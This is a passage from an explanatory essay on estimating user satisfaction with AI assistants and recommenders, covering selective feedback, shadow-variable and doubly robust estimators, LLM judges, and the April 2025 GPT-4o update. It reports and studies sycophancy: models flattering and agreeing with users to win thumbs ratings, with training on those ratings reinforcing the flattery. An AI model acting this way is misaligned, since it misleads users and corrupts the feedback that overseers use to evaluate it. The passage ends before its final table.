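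Goodbyes alone can't explain much of the 28% increase. If an extra 2% of replies contain "bye" and those replies earn hearts at twice the usual rate, the overall rate of hearts rises by about 2%. The general change in tone probably matters more. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length barely changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

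### What a 28% rise in hearts can mean

Meta assigned users at random, so the difference between versions is good evidence that the training caused the extra hearts. The researchers' 95% interval for the increase is 19% to 37% for the aggressive version and 0.7% to 19% for the moderate version.

Both intervals are calculated as if prompts were independent, but one user can leave several hearts. If everyone who gave hearts gave two, the variance would double. The moderate version's interval would then include zero, while the aggressive version's would still be above zero.

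What the increase says about satisfaction is harder to establish. If only satisfied users give hearts, then

$$P(\text{heart}) = P(Y=1)\times P(\text{heart}\mid Y=1).$$

The heart rate is satisfaction times willingness to react, and the test measures only the product. Suppose the baseline satisfied 60% of users, who gave hearts to 0.167% of replies. The aggressive version's result then has several possible explanations:

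| Satisfaction with the aggressive version | Satisfied users' heart rate | Overall heart rate |
|---|---|---|
| 77% | 0.167% | 0.128% |
| 60% | 0.213% | 0.128% |
| 50% | 0.256% | 0.128% |

The lower helpfulness score and the more cheerful tone make me doubt the first row, but they don't rule it out. Someone who wants company may be more satisfied with a cheerful reply that an expert annotator would rate lower.

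Conversation length could also affect the result, because Meta counted hearts per prompt. If 1,000 conversations with ten replies each produce ten hearts, the rate is 0.1%. If the assistant ends conversations sooner and the average falls to 7.8 replies, the same ten hearts give a rate of 0.128%. Conversations that were 22% shorter could therefore produce the whole increase without any additional hearts. Han and colleagues report neither conversation length nor retention for the three versions. Counting the share of users who gave at least one heart would have avoided this problem and matched the way Meta assigned people to versions.

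### Recovering satisfaction from two versions

An A/B test can do better if users can react both positively and negatively. Let $q_A$ and $q_B$ be the shares of users satisfied with versions A and B, each with $n$ users. As before, $r_+$ and $r_-$ are the reaction rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users. Suppose that these rates are the same for both versions. On average,

$$\text{up}_A=nq_Ar_+,\quad \text{up}_B=nq_Br_+,\quad \text{down}_A=n(1-q_A)r_-,\quad \text{down}_B=n(1-q_B)r_-.$$

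That makes four equations with four unknowns. Dividing A's counts by B's removes the reaction rates:

$$a=\frac{\text{up}_A}{\text{up}_B}=\frac{q_A}{q_B},\qquad b=\frac{\text{down}_A}{\text{down}_B}=\frac{1-q_A}{1-q_B}.$$

Replacing $q_A$ with $aq_B$ in the second equation gives $1-aq_B=b(1-q_B)$, and therefore

$$q_B=\frac{1-b}{a-b},\qquad q_A=a\,q_B.$$

For example, suppose each version has 100,000 users. A gets 3,000 thumbs-up and 4,000 thumbs-down, and B gets 3,500 and 3,000. Then $a$ is 0.857 and $b$ is 1.333, so A satisfies 60% of its users and B satisfies 70%. This implies that 5% of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied users react, which reproduces all four counts.

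The company had to assume only that, among equally satisfied users, the version doesn't affect who reacts. It didn't need to know how readily people click. In effect, the randomly assigned version serves as the shadow variable. With data on hearts alone, the same assumption would give the ratio of the two satisfaction rates but not the rates themselves.

*Statistical Analysis of Randomized Experiments with Nonignorable Missing Binary Outcomes* (Imai, 2007) used this assumption to analyse an experiment from the 2005 German election. Researchers asked 1,120 people online whether they intended to vote. They asked about half of these people two more questions, how they would vote and what obstacle they expected, since making a concrete plan may help people follow through. After the election, 21% of the planning group and 25% of the others didn't answer the follow-up survey. Imai worried that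 voting made people more willing to answer.

The planning questions raised turnout by an estimated 2.1 percentage points if answers were missing at random, and by 3.5 points if response depended on whether people had voted but not on their group. Both 95% intervals included zero. In a version that adjusted for recorded characteristics, Imai let the odds of answering differ up to threefold between the groups, separately for voters and non-voters. The estimates ranged from −7.5 to +13.4 points, even with more than three-quarters of people responding, although he considered the extreme cases unlikely. In the published paper, Imai (2009) says that the data can't directly verify the second assumption.

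The counts can sometimes refute the assumption that reaction rates are the same for both versions. Under that assumption, the better version must get more thumbs-up and fewer thumbs-down. If B gets more of both, the formula gives a satisfaction rate below 0% or above 100%, and the company knows that something other than satisfaction has changed.

Many violations pass this check. In the example with true rates of 60% and 70%, if B's tone raises satisfied users' reaction rate from 5% to 6%, B gets 4,200 thumbs-up instead of 3,500. The formula then returns 38% for A and 54% for B. Both figures look reasonable but are far too low, including A's, even though A's users behaved as before.

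The ranking is still correct in that case, but it isn't always. In the earlier comparison, the present assistant (A) received 350 thumbs-up and 450 thumbs-down, while the warmer, personalized one (B) received 520 and 350. The formula gives 31% for A and 47% for B, but the true values were 70% and 65%. Both estimates are far too low, and they rank the worse assistant higher.

Sampling error is also a problem when the versions are similar. In the example with 60% and 70%, the standard error of B's estimate is about 4 points. If B really satisfied 61% of users instead of 70%, the standard error would be more than 40 points, because $a$ and $b$ would both be close to 1 and the formula would divide one very small number by another. The method works best when the versions differ a lot, but that is also when people's reaction habits are most likely to differ. Star ratings are even harder to handle,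 since a five-star scale would require at least five versions.

People may also not use the version they are assigned, such as when someone given a personalized assistant switches its memory off. *Semiparametric Inference of the Complier Average Causal Effect with Nonignorable Missing Outcomes* (2014) extends this analysis to trials where some people don't take the assigned treatment and the outcome is continuous. It estimates the effect on people who follow their assignment, and still requires that whether people respond depends on the outcome and not directly on the treatment.

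A company can design the test to make the assumption more plausible. Both versions should have the same buttons in the same places and, as far as possible, the same tone, so that memory is the only difference. The company could also randomize which users it asks for feedback.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's test had more kinds of evidence than Meta's. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that ChatGPT flattered them absurdly. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring an earlier version of the model the next day.

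OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of the tests before launch.

| Evidence | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good, but no launch test measured sycophancy |
| A/B tests with a small share of users | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns | Users seemed to like the new model |
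| Expert testers | Extended conversations with the model | Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off |

OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called the decision "the wrong call". *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reports from current and former employees that OpenAI had A/B tested several candidate versions. Users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH did too much to keep conversations going and to validate the user.

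The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had set up a chat channel before the launch to discuss the problem of sycophancy. The concern may never have reached the formal test results, but the public record doesn't show whether it did.

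Thumbs ratings were also part of the cause, because the update had added a training reward based on them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The company had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

Using the same kind of signal for training and testing is risky because the errors reinforce each other. If people give thumbs-up ratings to flattery, training on those ratings produces more flattery, and a test that counts them then shows an improvement. In the five-star example from the Yahoo! study, one bias similarly raised both the predictions and the ratings used to check them.

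An A/B test also compares a new version only with the current one. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which was among the last couple of updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic. A new version that was just as sycophantic would have looked acceptable in a test against it.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In its longer account, it said it would also change its launch process by adding tests for sycophancy, offering some early versions to volunteers, and giving more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems such as unreliability or poor personality, even when A/B tests look good. This commitment matters most here because it lets other evidence override the reaction counts.

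### When everyone gives feedback

Correcting perfectly for missing feedback from silent users would probably not have stopped the launch of the GPT-4o update. OpenAI could see whether every user in the test came back, including those who never clicked thumbs up or down, and return visits also favoured HH. Selective clicking may have contributed, but outsiders can't tell because OpenAI hasn't published the counts.

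The other problem is the gap between satisfaction and later benefit. Suppose 1,000 people ask an assistant about a dispute, and all of them rate the reply. 800 are in the right and 200 are in the wrong. People approve 90% of the time when the assistant takes their side and 50% of the time when it doesn't.

| | Honest version | Version that always agrees |
|---|---|---|
| People who get an accurate answer | 1,000 | 800 |
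| People who approve | 820 | 900 |

The agreeable version wins by eight points and misleads 200 people. Weights, bounds and shadow variables can't fix this, because no feedback is missing. These methods would correctly recover the approval rate, but the company would still choose the worse adviser. It would need to measure something else, such as whether the advice was accurate.

Experiments have found the same pattern. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who used the sycophantic model afterwards rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The researchers asked participants for these ratings, so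 differences in who chose to click can't explain them. Being less willing to apologize isn't always a harm, since some participants may have had little to apologize for. But the effects were larger in a companion experiment with fictional disputes where people generally agreed that the user was in the wrong. The version published in *Science* in 2026 covers three experiments with 2,405 people.

Meta chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention, and OpenAI counted return visits in favour of HH. If flattery also brings people back, as the intention to return suggests, retention can't serve as an independent check on approval.

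Asking people later may work better, at least for some harms. Sharma and colleagues found that users who had acted on Claude's judgment gave low ratings, which suggests as much. The exception was users who had adopted a false belief and seemed to act on it. They still rated their conversations above the baseline, and most continued to express the belief instead of regret. A follow-up survey could therefore detect advice that people came to regret but would miss errors they never noticed.

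Anthropic warns that these voluntary ratings probably over-represent both very good and very bad conversations. The potentially harmful patterns became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues consider one possible explanation: better models make fewer basic mistakes, so users have fewer to report, and emotional conversations make up a larger share of those rated. If so, improving the model changed who left feedback, which the two-version formula assumes does not happen.

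Replacing users with a model trained on human preferences may not solve the problem. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a person's judgment and generated 32 replies to each. When they used a standard preference model to pick the best replies, the share that took over the person's judgment changed little. That model had been trained to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness.

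### Personalization and agreement

A personalized assistant may be especially likely to earn approval by agreeing. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. They then gave several models either the students' chat histories or memory profiles summarizing those histories, and asked the models for advice on personal disputes posted to an online forum. A language model judged whether each reply found any fault with the person asking.

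Memory profiles increased agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini, compared with no history. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change, so memory does not necessarily increase agreement. Some of the increase may come from long input in general, since Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable when it was given artificial conversations unrelated to the user.

The form of an assistant's memory seems to affect its accuracy. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested three memory systems on artificial conversations in which a user expresses a misconception. The models departed from the correct answer more often with a memory system than with the plain chat history, and much of the increase came from the step that extracts memories from the conversation. A company that compares its personalized assistant only with one that has no history could therefore blame personalization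 for errors caused by how the assistant summarizes conversations.

Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, found more mixed effects. They gave nine models invented user profiles with traits such as age, education and personality, and had a language model judge compare the replies with those written without a profile. On open-ended requests for advice, the judge found the personalized reply more emotionally validating in 66% of pairs and more hedged or deferential in 70%. But it found the personalized reply more accepting of the user's framing of the problem in only 27%, because the models questioned the user's assumptions more often when they had a profile.

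In debates the effect was the opposite, and personalized replies were more open to the user's position in 70% of pairs. Over ten rounds of argument, a profile alone didn't make the one model tested abandon its position significantly more often, but the model abandoned it more often when the opponent also argued from personal experience. On factual questions, Kelley and Riedl found no systematic increase in sycophancy from personalization. That doesn't necessarily conflict with *Recalling Too Well*, because a personality profile contains no misconception for the model to repeat.

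A personalized assistant could therefore win an A/B test by being warmer or more agreeable, without giving better advice. Besides counting reactions, the company would need to compare the two versions on questions with known answers, while giving both versions access to real users' memories.

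## Language models standing in for listeners and viewers

A live test gives a company new reactions, but most users still give no feedback. An LLM judge could estimate the missing reactions, but an ordinary one scores how good something is for people in general. A *personalized judge* is also given the user's history or a written profile, and predicts whether that person would be satisfied. Researchers at Spotify, Netflix and the University of A Coruña have tried this with podcasts, homepage rows and films.

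### Podcast episodes and a leaning to approve

*Evaluating Podcast Recommendations with Profile-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge* (Fabbri, Wang and colleagues at Spotify, 2025) compared a language model's judgments with those of 47 podcast listeners. GPT-4.1 first summarized each person's last 90 days of listening in a short profile covering topics, preferred formats, how much of each episode they finished, and how widely they explored. Using the profile and a description of a recommended episode, the same model then reasoned step by step about whether the episode suited the listener and gave a verdict. In a second task, it chose between two lists of three episodes from competing recommenders. The listeners could play the episodes and answered the same questions about their own recommendations, giving 277 episode ratings and 47 comparisons of lists.

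The judge and the listener agreed on 75% of episodes. The judge approved and the listener did not on another 17%, which leaves about 8% where only the listener approved. The area under the ROC curve was 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If that figure comes from the judge's yes-or-no verdicts, and most episodes suited their listeners, these results imply that listeners approved of about 72% of episodes. A judge that approved everything would then have agreed with them 72% of the time. The actual judge would have approved 89% of the episodes that listeners approved of and 60% of the rest.

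On lists, the judge agreed with 66% of listeners, compared with 51% for a simple measure of text similarity. Listeners called eight ties and the judge called only one, so in at least seven of the judge's 16 disagreements with listeners, the listener had no preference.

Fabbri and colleagues attribute the extra approvals to language models' known tendency to rate generously. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found the same tendency in 12 judges that scored single replies from 1 to 10. The judges nearly always gave good replies high scores, often above 8, but they scored worse replies only slightly lower.

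Prompting can reduce the problem. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), GPT-5.4 had a false positive rate of 43%. Adding a sentence to the prompt asking for conservative judgments raised its agreement with people from 0.40 to 0.48 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The newer GPT-5.5 reached 0.59, and agreement between experts was 0.72.

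### Plays, skips and base rates

*From Prompting to Behavioral Alignment* (Ziabari, Chan and colleagues, 2026) compares a language-model judge with what Netflix users did, not with their stated opinions. The judge reads up to 50 past viewing events, the time and device, and one row of titles from the homepage, then predicts whether the user will play anything from that row. When a user plays a title, the researchers label its row a "play" and every row above it a "skip", assuming that the user saw them all. Visits in which the user plays nothing therefore produce no labels, although they may be the least satisfying.

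The researchers balanced the data so that half the rows were plays. They then gave an untrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, ten different prompts, including these five:

| Prompt | "Play" predictions for each "skip" | Share predicted as "play" |
|---|---|---|
| Will the user play something? | 3.01 | 75% |
| Will the user skip the row? | 20.08 | 95% |
| Explain briefly, then predict | 0.79 | 44% |
| Explain briefly, with the question about skipping | 0.34 | 25% |
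| Analyse habits over time, then predict | 34.23 | 97% |

The correct share is 50%, but a team that used predicted plays to estimate a policy's value could get anything from 25% to 97% from the same logs by rewording the prompt. Ziabari and colleagues point out that a pre-trained model has no information about how often people play the rows they see.

A viewing history can also support either answer, so a convincing explanation is weak evidence that a judge's verdict is right. The researchers had a more capable model write one explanation for a play and one for a skip in each of 1,246 cases. After they removed every pair with a factual error, 960 remained. In one pair, the explanation for a play cited the user's recent light-hearted viewing, while the explanation for a skip cited a long-standing taste for intense drama.

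The researchers trained the small model on the logs, first using explanations that matched what users did, then teaching it to prefer those explanations to the opposite ones. This training lowered its ratio of plays to skips to 1.05. It also raised its score on a measure that gives both outcomes equal weight by 32%, level with Netflix's existing evaluator, a neural network with hand-built inputs. The paper reports only relative gains, so it doesn't show how often either evaluator is right.

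A judge that looks unbiased on balanced data can still give a badly wrong average in use. Suppose it correctly labels 75% of plays and 75% of skips. On balanced data, it predicts a play half the time, which matches the true rate. If users play 5% of rows, it predicts a play for 0.05 × 75% + 0.95 × 25% = 27.5% of them.

A company with a chat assistant could train a similar judge on thumbs ratings, but the judge would learn the opinions of people who leave ratings, as the prediction model for policy A did.

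### Unrated films and famous titles

*User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (July 2026) uses a language model to label films that users never rated. The data cover 500 MovieLens users and 31 recommender configurations. The model, Llama 4 Scout, read 80% of each user's ratings, and the researchers kept the other 20% for testing. They compared three versions of the labeling model. One read a summary of the user's tastes and instructions for applying it, both written by the same model, another read the ratings themselves, and the third read both.

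The researchers first had the judge label the test films, which users had already rated. Its labels were off by 0.62 to 1.11 stars on average, depending on the version of the judge and whether it also read plot descriptions. Even so, replacing users' ratings with these labels changed the order of at most 4% of pairs of recommenders.

The judge then labelled unrated films from the recommenders' top-100 lists, which the standard test counts as irrelevant. With these labels added, 9% to 11% of recommender pairs changed order. To see whether the new order reflected less popularity bias, the researchers measured the correlation between the recommenders' scores and the average popularity of their recommendations. They repeated the test on Goodbooks, a collection restricted to 10,000 popular books. The table shows how that correlation changed on two common ranking measures, average precision (AP)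 and NDCG, when the judge labelled only unrated items. Negative numbers mean a weaker correlation.

| What the judge read | MovieLens, AP | MovieLens, NDCG | Goodbooks, AP | Goodbooks, NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | −0.15 | −0.14 | +0.01 | +0.18 |
| Ratings | +0.04 | −0.09 | −0.06 | +0.08 |
| Both | −0.21 | −0.20 | −0.02 | +0.06 |

The paper concludes that the labels reduce popularity bias for films but can increase it when every candidate is already famous. The increase for books is clear on only one of the two measures.

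The proposed explanation is that a list of past ratings names many popular films, which may trigger the model's learned associations between famous titles and praise. A summary would leave out most of those titles. But the judge that read both the list and the summary produced the largest reduction, and the paper's example summary also names about twenty well-known films.

A weaker link to popularity isn't necessarily an improvement, either, because random labels would also weaken it. Cañamares and Castells showed that popularity is sometimes good evidence of quality. Nobody asked the 500 users whether they would have liked the newly labelled films.

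Famous items can also make a judge look more accurate than it is. *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations* (2026) cites memorization rates of 81% for GPT-4 and 13% for Llama 3.1 405B on MovieLens-1M, an older and smaller film dataset. If a judge was trained on the test data, some of its accuracy on rated films may come from memorized ratings. It can't have memorized ratings that nobody gave, so its accuracy on unrated films could be lower.

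### Profiles built from what users were shown

A profile drawn from behaviour covers only the tastes the user had a chance to show. Suppose 1,000 listeners would all enjoy comedy podcasts, but the old recommender offered comedy to only 100 of them. The other 900 profiles don't mention comedy. If the judge rejects whatever a profile doesn't support, a policy that recommends comedy to everyone scores 10% instead of 100%, because the judge counts a lack of exposure as dislike. Some of the Spotify listeners complained of related problems, such as missing favourite hosts and too much weight on recent listening.

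Profiles drawn from chats can also contain false information. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had a model extract facts about users from real and artificial conversations. Annotators found problems with 22% more of the facts from real conversations than from artificial ones. The most common problem was generalizing from too little evidence. For example, the model concluded that someone "is learning French" from a single translation request.

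If an assistant and its judge use the same profile, errors in it affect both. For example, the assistant might add French exercises to a reply, and the judge might count them as good personalization, even though the user only needed one sentence translated and would find the exercises irritating.

The same study suggests that judges favour personalization even when the profile is right. Annotators thought that about 20% of the facts should affect the reply to a given prompt, while five language models chose 40% to 60%. When the models wrote replies using facts the annotators had approved, the annotators considered 54.6% of those replies no better than a generic one. As judges, all five models rated the personalized replies higher on average than the annotators did.

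Several open-weight judges gave extra credit for openly mentioning a personal detail, such as "Given your interest in machine learning". The annotators were almost indifferent to such mentions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 penalized them. When a company compares a personalized assistant with a generic one, this bias matters more than a general tendency to approve, because it affects the two versions differently.

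### A label for every gap

Policy A, the hypothetical assistant from earlier, served 10,000 users, of whom 9,200 left no reaction. Suppose a judge labels 80% of those silent users satisfied. Adding the 350 users who gave a thumbs-up makes 7,710 satisfied users, so the company could report 77% satisfaction, based on 10,000 labels, with a margin of error of less than one point. The true figure is 70%. The margin doesn't account for the judge's errors, even though the judge supplied 92% of the labels. The worst-case bounds of 3.5% and 95.5% still apply, but readers of the company's report would no longer see the missing data that makes them necessary.

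A team might defend the labels by citing how often the judge agrees with users. It can usually check this only where users left ratings. If agreement is 90% on the 1% of pairs that users rated and 60% on the rest, overall agreement is

$$0.01 \times 90\% + 0.99 \times 60\% = 60.3\%.$$

The team would see only the 90%. In the full MovieLens data, users have rated just 0.18% of all user-film pairs.

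A judge that approves too readily is likely to do worse on unrated items, because people tend to choose and rate things they like. The podcast judge approved an estimated 89% of suitable episodes and 60% of unsuitable ones, and it agreed with listeners 75% of the time when about 72% of the episodes were suitable. If only 20% had been suitable, the same rates would have given 50% agreement, and the judge would have put the share of suitable episodes at 66%.

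Adding more judges might not reveal the error. When Zhang and colleagues compared five models' decisions about which facts were relevant, the models had an average kappa of 0.60 with each other but only 0.30 with the annotators.

### Readers of a profile and the users themselves

Some studies report much higher agreement with people, but those people are not the users. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a judge and human annotators preferred the same reply in 2,758 of 2,830 pairs, or 97.5%. The judge and the annotators both had a list of what the user wanted from the answer, and the researchers had built each pair so that one reply followed the list and the other avoided it. Annotators scored the replies that followed the list around 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the user's criteria, and the others around 1.5.

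Without the list, no model chose correctly more than 75.94% of the time in any of the three subject areas. Giving standard models the user's raw history lowered their accuracy. Working out what a person wants was evidently much harder than checking a reply against a list, and a company with only logs has to work it out.

*Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (Li, Zhong and Kamalloo, 2026) compares an LLM judge with human judges on questions from the URS Bench benchmark. Nine computer science graduate students made 419 judgments, comparing pairs of replies with a user profile in view. The LLM judge agreed with the students' majority choice 90% of the time. This shows that the judge interprets a profile much as a student does, but both lacked any information about the user that the profile leaves out.

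*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could predict individuals' choices. Thirty-two trained annotators compared chatbot replies for helpfulness or harmlessness, with "neutral" as a third option. Models given no information about the annotator predicted the choice correctly 50% of the time for helpfulness and 45% for harmlessness. The recommended set-up, which added eight of the annotator's earlier choices and spoken explanations, reached 56% and 58%.

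| Study | Whose judgment the model had to match | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Annotators with the user's criteria | 97.5% |
| Li and colleagues | Majority of students with a profile | 90% |
| Fabbri and colleagues | Listeners, on their own episodes | 75% |
| Fabbri and colleagues | Listeners, on their own lists (ties allowed) | 66% |
| He and colleagues | Individual annotators (three options) | 56–58% |

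The tasks differ so much in difficulty that who did the judging can't explain the whole gap. The last study also used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may do better. It didn't measure how often annotators would repeat their own choices, so even a perfect judge might fall well short of 100%.

Its most worrying result is that the tailored judges were right about 36% of the time when an annotator disagreed with the majority, which happened on roughly a fifth of items. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. Averaged over all set-ups, the judges also did no better than always guessing that annotator's most frequent answer. This matters because the main reason to personalize is to serve people whose preferences differ from the average.

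Even people reading the same profile often disagree about which reply would suit the user better when the replies were not deliberately written to differ. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) asked annotators which of two systems a described user would find more satisfying. The annotators agreed with LLM judges in 59% of ratings and with each other in 47%. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), the researchers themselves read student profiles and chose the answer each student would prefer. They agreed with each other on 55% of the comparisons where the judge was least confident and 82% of those where it was most confident.

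### When rankings survive wrong labels

Defenders of LLM judges can reply that a company needs to know which policy is better, not how each user felt, and that errors in individual labels may cancel out in that comparison. Li and colleagues had a second model rescore more than 10,000 replies. Its scores differed from the first judge's by about one point out of ten, but the two judges ranked the systems almost identically, with a correlation of 0.945. This shows that a constant difference in severity doesn't change a ranking, but both judges could still share a bias.

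Errors of up to 1.11 stars in the film labels barely changed the ranking of recommenders. This seems to be stronger evidence, but much of the agreement between the rankings may come from how unrated films were treated. Films a user hadn't rated counted as irrelevant under both sets of labels, so recommenders got credit for finding the same films under both. The recommenders also included a random one and one based purely on popularity, so some pairs were probably easy to rank.

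A short formula shows what the defence requires. Let $s$ be the share of satisfying replies that the judge approves, and $f$ the share of unsatisfying replies that it approves. A policy with true value $V(\pi)$ then gets an average score of

$$f + (s-f)\,V(\pi).$$

If $s$ is larger than $f$ and both are the same for the two policies, the better policy gets the higher score. With the podcast judge's rates of 89% and 60%, policy A's true value of 70% becomes 80.3%. Policy B, the warmer, personalized assistant, has a true value of 65%, which becomes 78.9%. The order is still right, but the gap shrinks from 5 points to 1.4, and detecting it would take about nine times as many labels as detecting the original gap.

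Now suppose the judge overrates replies that mention the user's interests and approves 65% of B's unsatisfying replies instead of 60%. B's score rises to 80.6%, putting the worse assistant ahead. Any approval rate above about 64% for these replies reverses the order. The judges in the study by Zhang and colleagues overrated personalized replies, so this kind of error is plausible.

*User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* raises a related concern, that an LLM judge may favour recommenders built on language models. With chat assistants, both policies are language models, and the judge's style may be closer to one of them. The company would need to estimate $s$ and $f$ separately for each version, using ratings from its own users, including those who normally leave none.

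## Combining model ratings with an unrepresentative set of human ratings

A company can estimate an LLM judge's error by also having people rate some replies. Suppose the judge approves 80% of 10,000 replies. The company draws another 400 replies at random from the same traffic and finds out whether each one satisfied its user. The judge approves 324 of them (81%), but only 276 (69%) satisfied the user. The judge's approval rate is therefore 12 points too high, and the corrected estimate of the satisfaction rate is 80% − 12 points = 68%.

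Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this method for any machine-learning predictions. If $f$ is the judge's verdict, $N$ the number of replies that only the judge has rated and $n$ the number that people have rated as well, the estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(X_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(f(X_j) - Y_j\big).$$

The method requires no assumption about the judge's accuracy, because the judge's average error on a random sample is an unbiased estimate of its average error on the rest of the data, whatever causes the errors. The formula is the doubly robust estimator used earlier for movie ratings, with the same weight on every human rating.

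The judge's 10,000 verdicts may add less precision than one would expect from so many. The 400 human ratings alone give an estimate of 69% with a margin of error of 4.5 points. If the judge wrongly approved 60 of the 400 human-rated replies and wrongly rejected 12, the corrected estimate has a margin of 4.1 points. Adding about 100 human ratings would have reduced the margin by the same amount.

A poor judge can make the margin wider than it would be without one. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by multiplying the judge's verdicts by a weight $\lambda$. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the formula above. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, even if the judge is biased. In the example, the best $\lambda$ is about 0.63 and reduces the margin to 3.8 points.

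*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculates how many human ratings a study needs when an LLM judge also provides ratings. If the judge's ratings explain 70% of the variance in human ratings, one planned study needs either 65 human ratings and 2,000 judge ratings, or 100 human ratings and 400 judge ratings. If they explain none of the variance, using the judge doesn't reduce the number of human ratings needed. In the example, the judge's ratings explain about 31% of the variance.

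### Why thumbs ratings cannot supply the correction

All of this requires the human ratings to be a random sample. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) points out that the usual setup corresponds to data missing completely at random. A company can rule that out for its thumbs ratings.

Policy A, the hypothetical assistant from earlier, satisfies 70% of its users. A judge that approves 89% of satisfying replies and 60% of unsatisfying ones would estimate that rate at 80.3%. Among the 800 users who clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the judge approves 73% of the replies, but only 44% of the users were satisfied. Subtracting this 29-point gap from 80.3% gives a corrected estimate of 51%, which is 19 points too low, a larger error than the judge's original 10-point overestimate.

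### An estimator for biased samples of raters

Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) drop the requirement of a random sample in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*. They consider two ways human ratings can be unrepresentative. The raters and replies may differ from those the company cares about, as when young crowdworkers rate a health chatbot whose users are mostly older. Some raters may also not finish, perhaps because they don't want to read upsetting content.

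Their method first asks a language model to rate each reply in the role of a person with a given gender, race, age and education. It then trains a second model, $\hat{\mu}$, to predict human ratings from this role-played rating $\hat{Y}$ and from $W$, which stands for the rater's traits and the content. The estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{i=1}^{N_t}\hat{\mu}(W_i,\hat{Y}_i) + \frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{j=1}^{N_s}\frac{\hat{\omega}(W_j)}{\hat{\pi}(W_j)}\,R_j\,\big(Y_j-\hat{\mu}(W_j,\hat{Y}_j)\big).$$

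The first sum covers the $N_t$ cases in the target population and needs no human ratings. The second covers the $N_s$ cases given to raters, with $R_j = 1$ if the rater finished. The ratio $\omega$ is the frequency of a combination of rater and content in the target population divided by its frequency among the cases given to raters, and $\pi$ is the probability that the rater finishes, given that combination.

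For example, suppose 60% of an assistant's users are young and 40% are older, and that 80% of the young users and 50% of the older users are satisfied. The true average is 68%. The company recruits 800 young and 200 older raters, and 90% of the young raters and 80% of the older raters finish. A crude model predicts a 75% chance of satisfaction for every user.

| | Young | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Finished ratings | 720 | 160 |
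| Average rating minus prediction | +5 points | −25 points |
| Weight ($\omega/\pi$) | 0.75 / 0.9 = 0.83 | 2 / 0.8 = 2.5 |
| Contribution to the correction | +3 points | −10 points |

The correction of −7 points lowers the estimate from 75% to 68%. With equal weights, the estimate would have been 74.5%, the plain average of the finished ratings.

Estimating the weights is harder when $W$ includes text. Guerdan and colleagues represent each exchange by 15 numbers, but errors in $\hat{\omega}$ and $\hat{\pi}$ still compound when one is divided by the other. They therefore estimate the ratio directly, by finding the function $\beta$ that minimizes

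$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{raters}}\big[R\,\beta(W)^2\big] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}\big[\beta(W)\big].$$

For the older group in the example, this expression is $0.2 \times 0.8 \times \beta^2 - 2 \times 0.4 \times \beta$. It is smallest at $\beta = 2.5$, which is the correct weight. The calculation never divides one estimated probability by another.

### Results on three datasets

Guerdan and colleagues tested the estimator on three datasets, varying the judge's quality, the mismatch between the raters and the target population, and the dropout rate. One is fully synthetic. Another has helpfulness ratings from 1 to 100 for each reply in 1,000 conversations from PRISM, a collection of chats with language models. The third has safety ratings from 1 to 4 for 300 conversations from DICES.

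In the table, error is the average distance from the true mean, in points on each dataset's scale. Coverage is the share of 95% confidence intervals that contain the true mean, so it should be about 95%.

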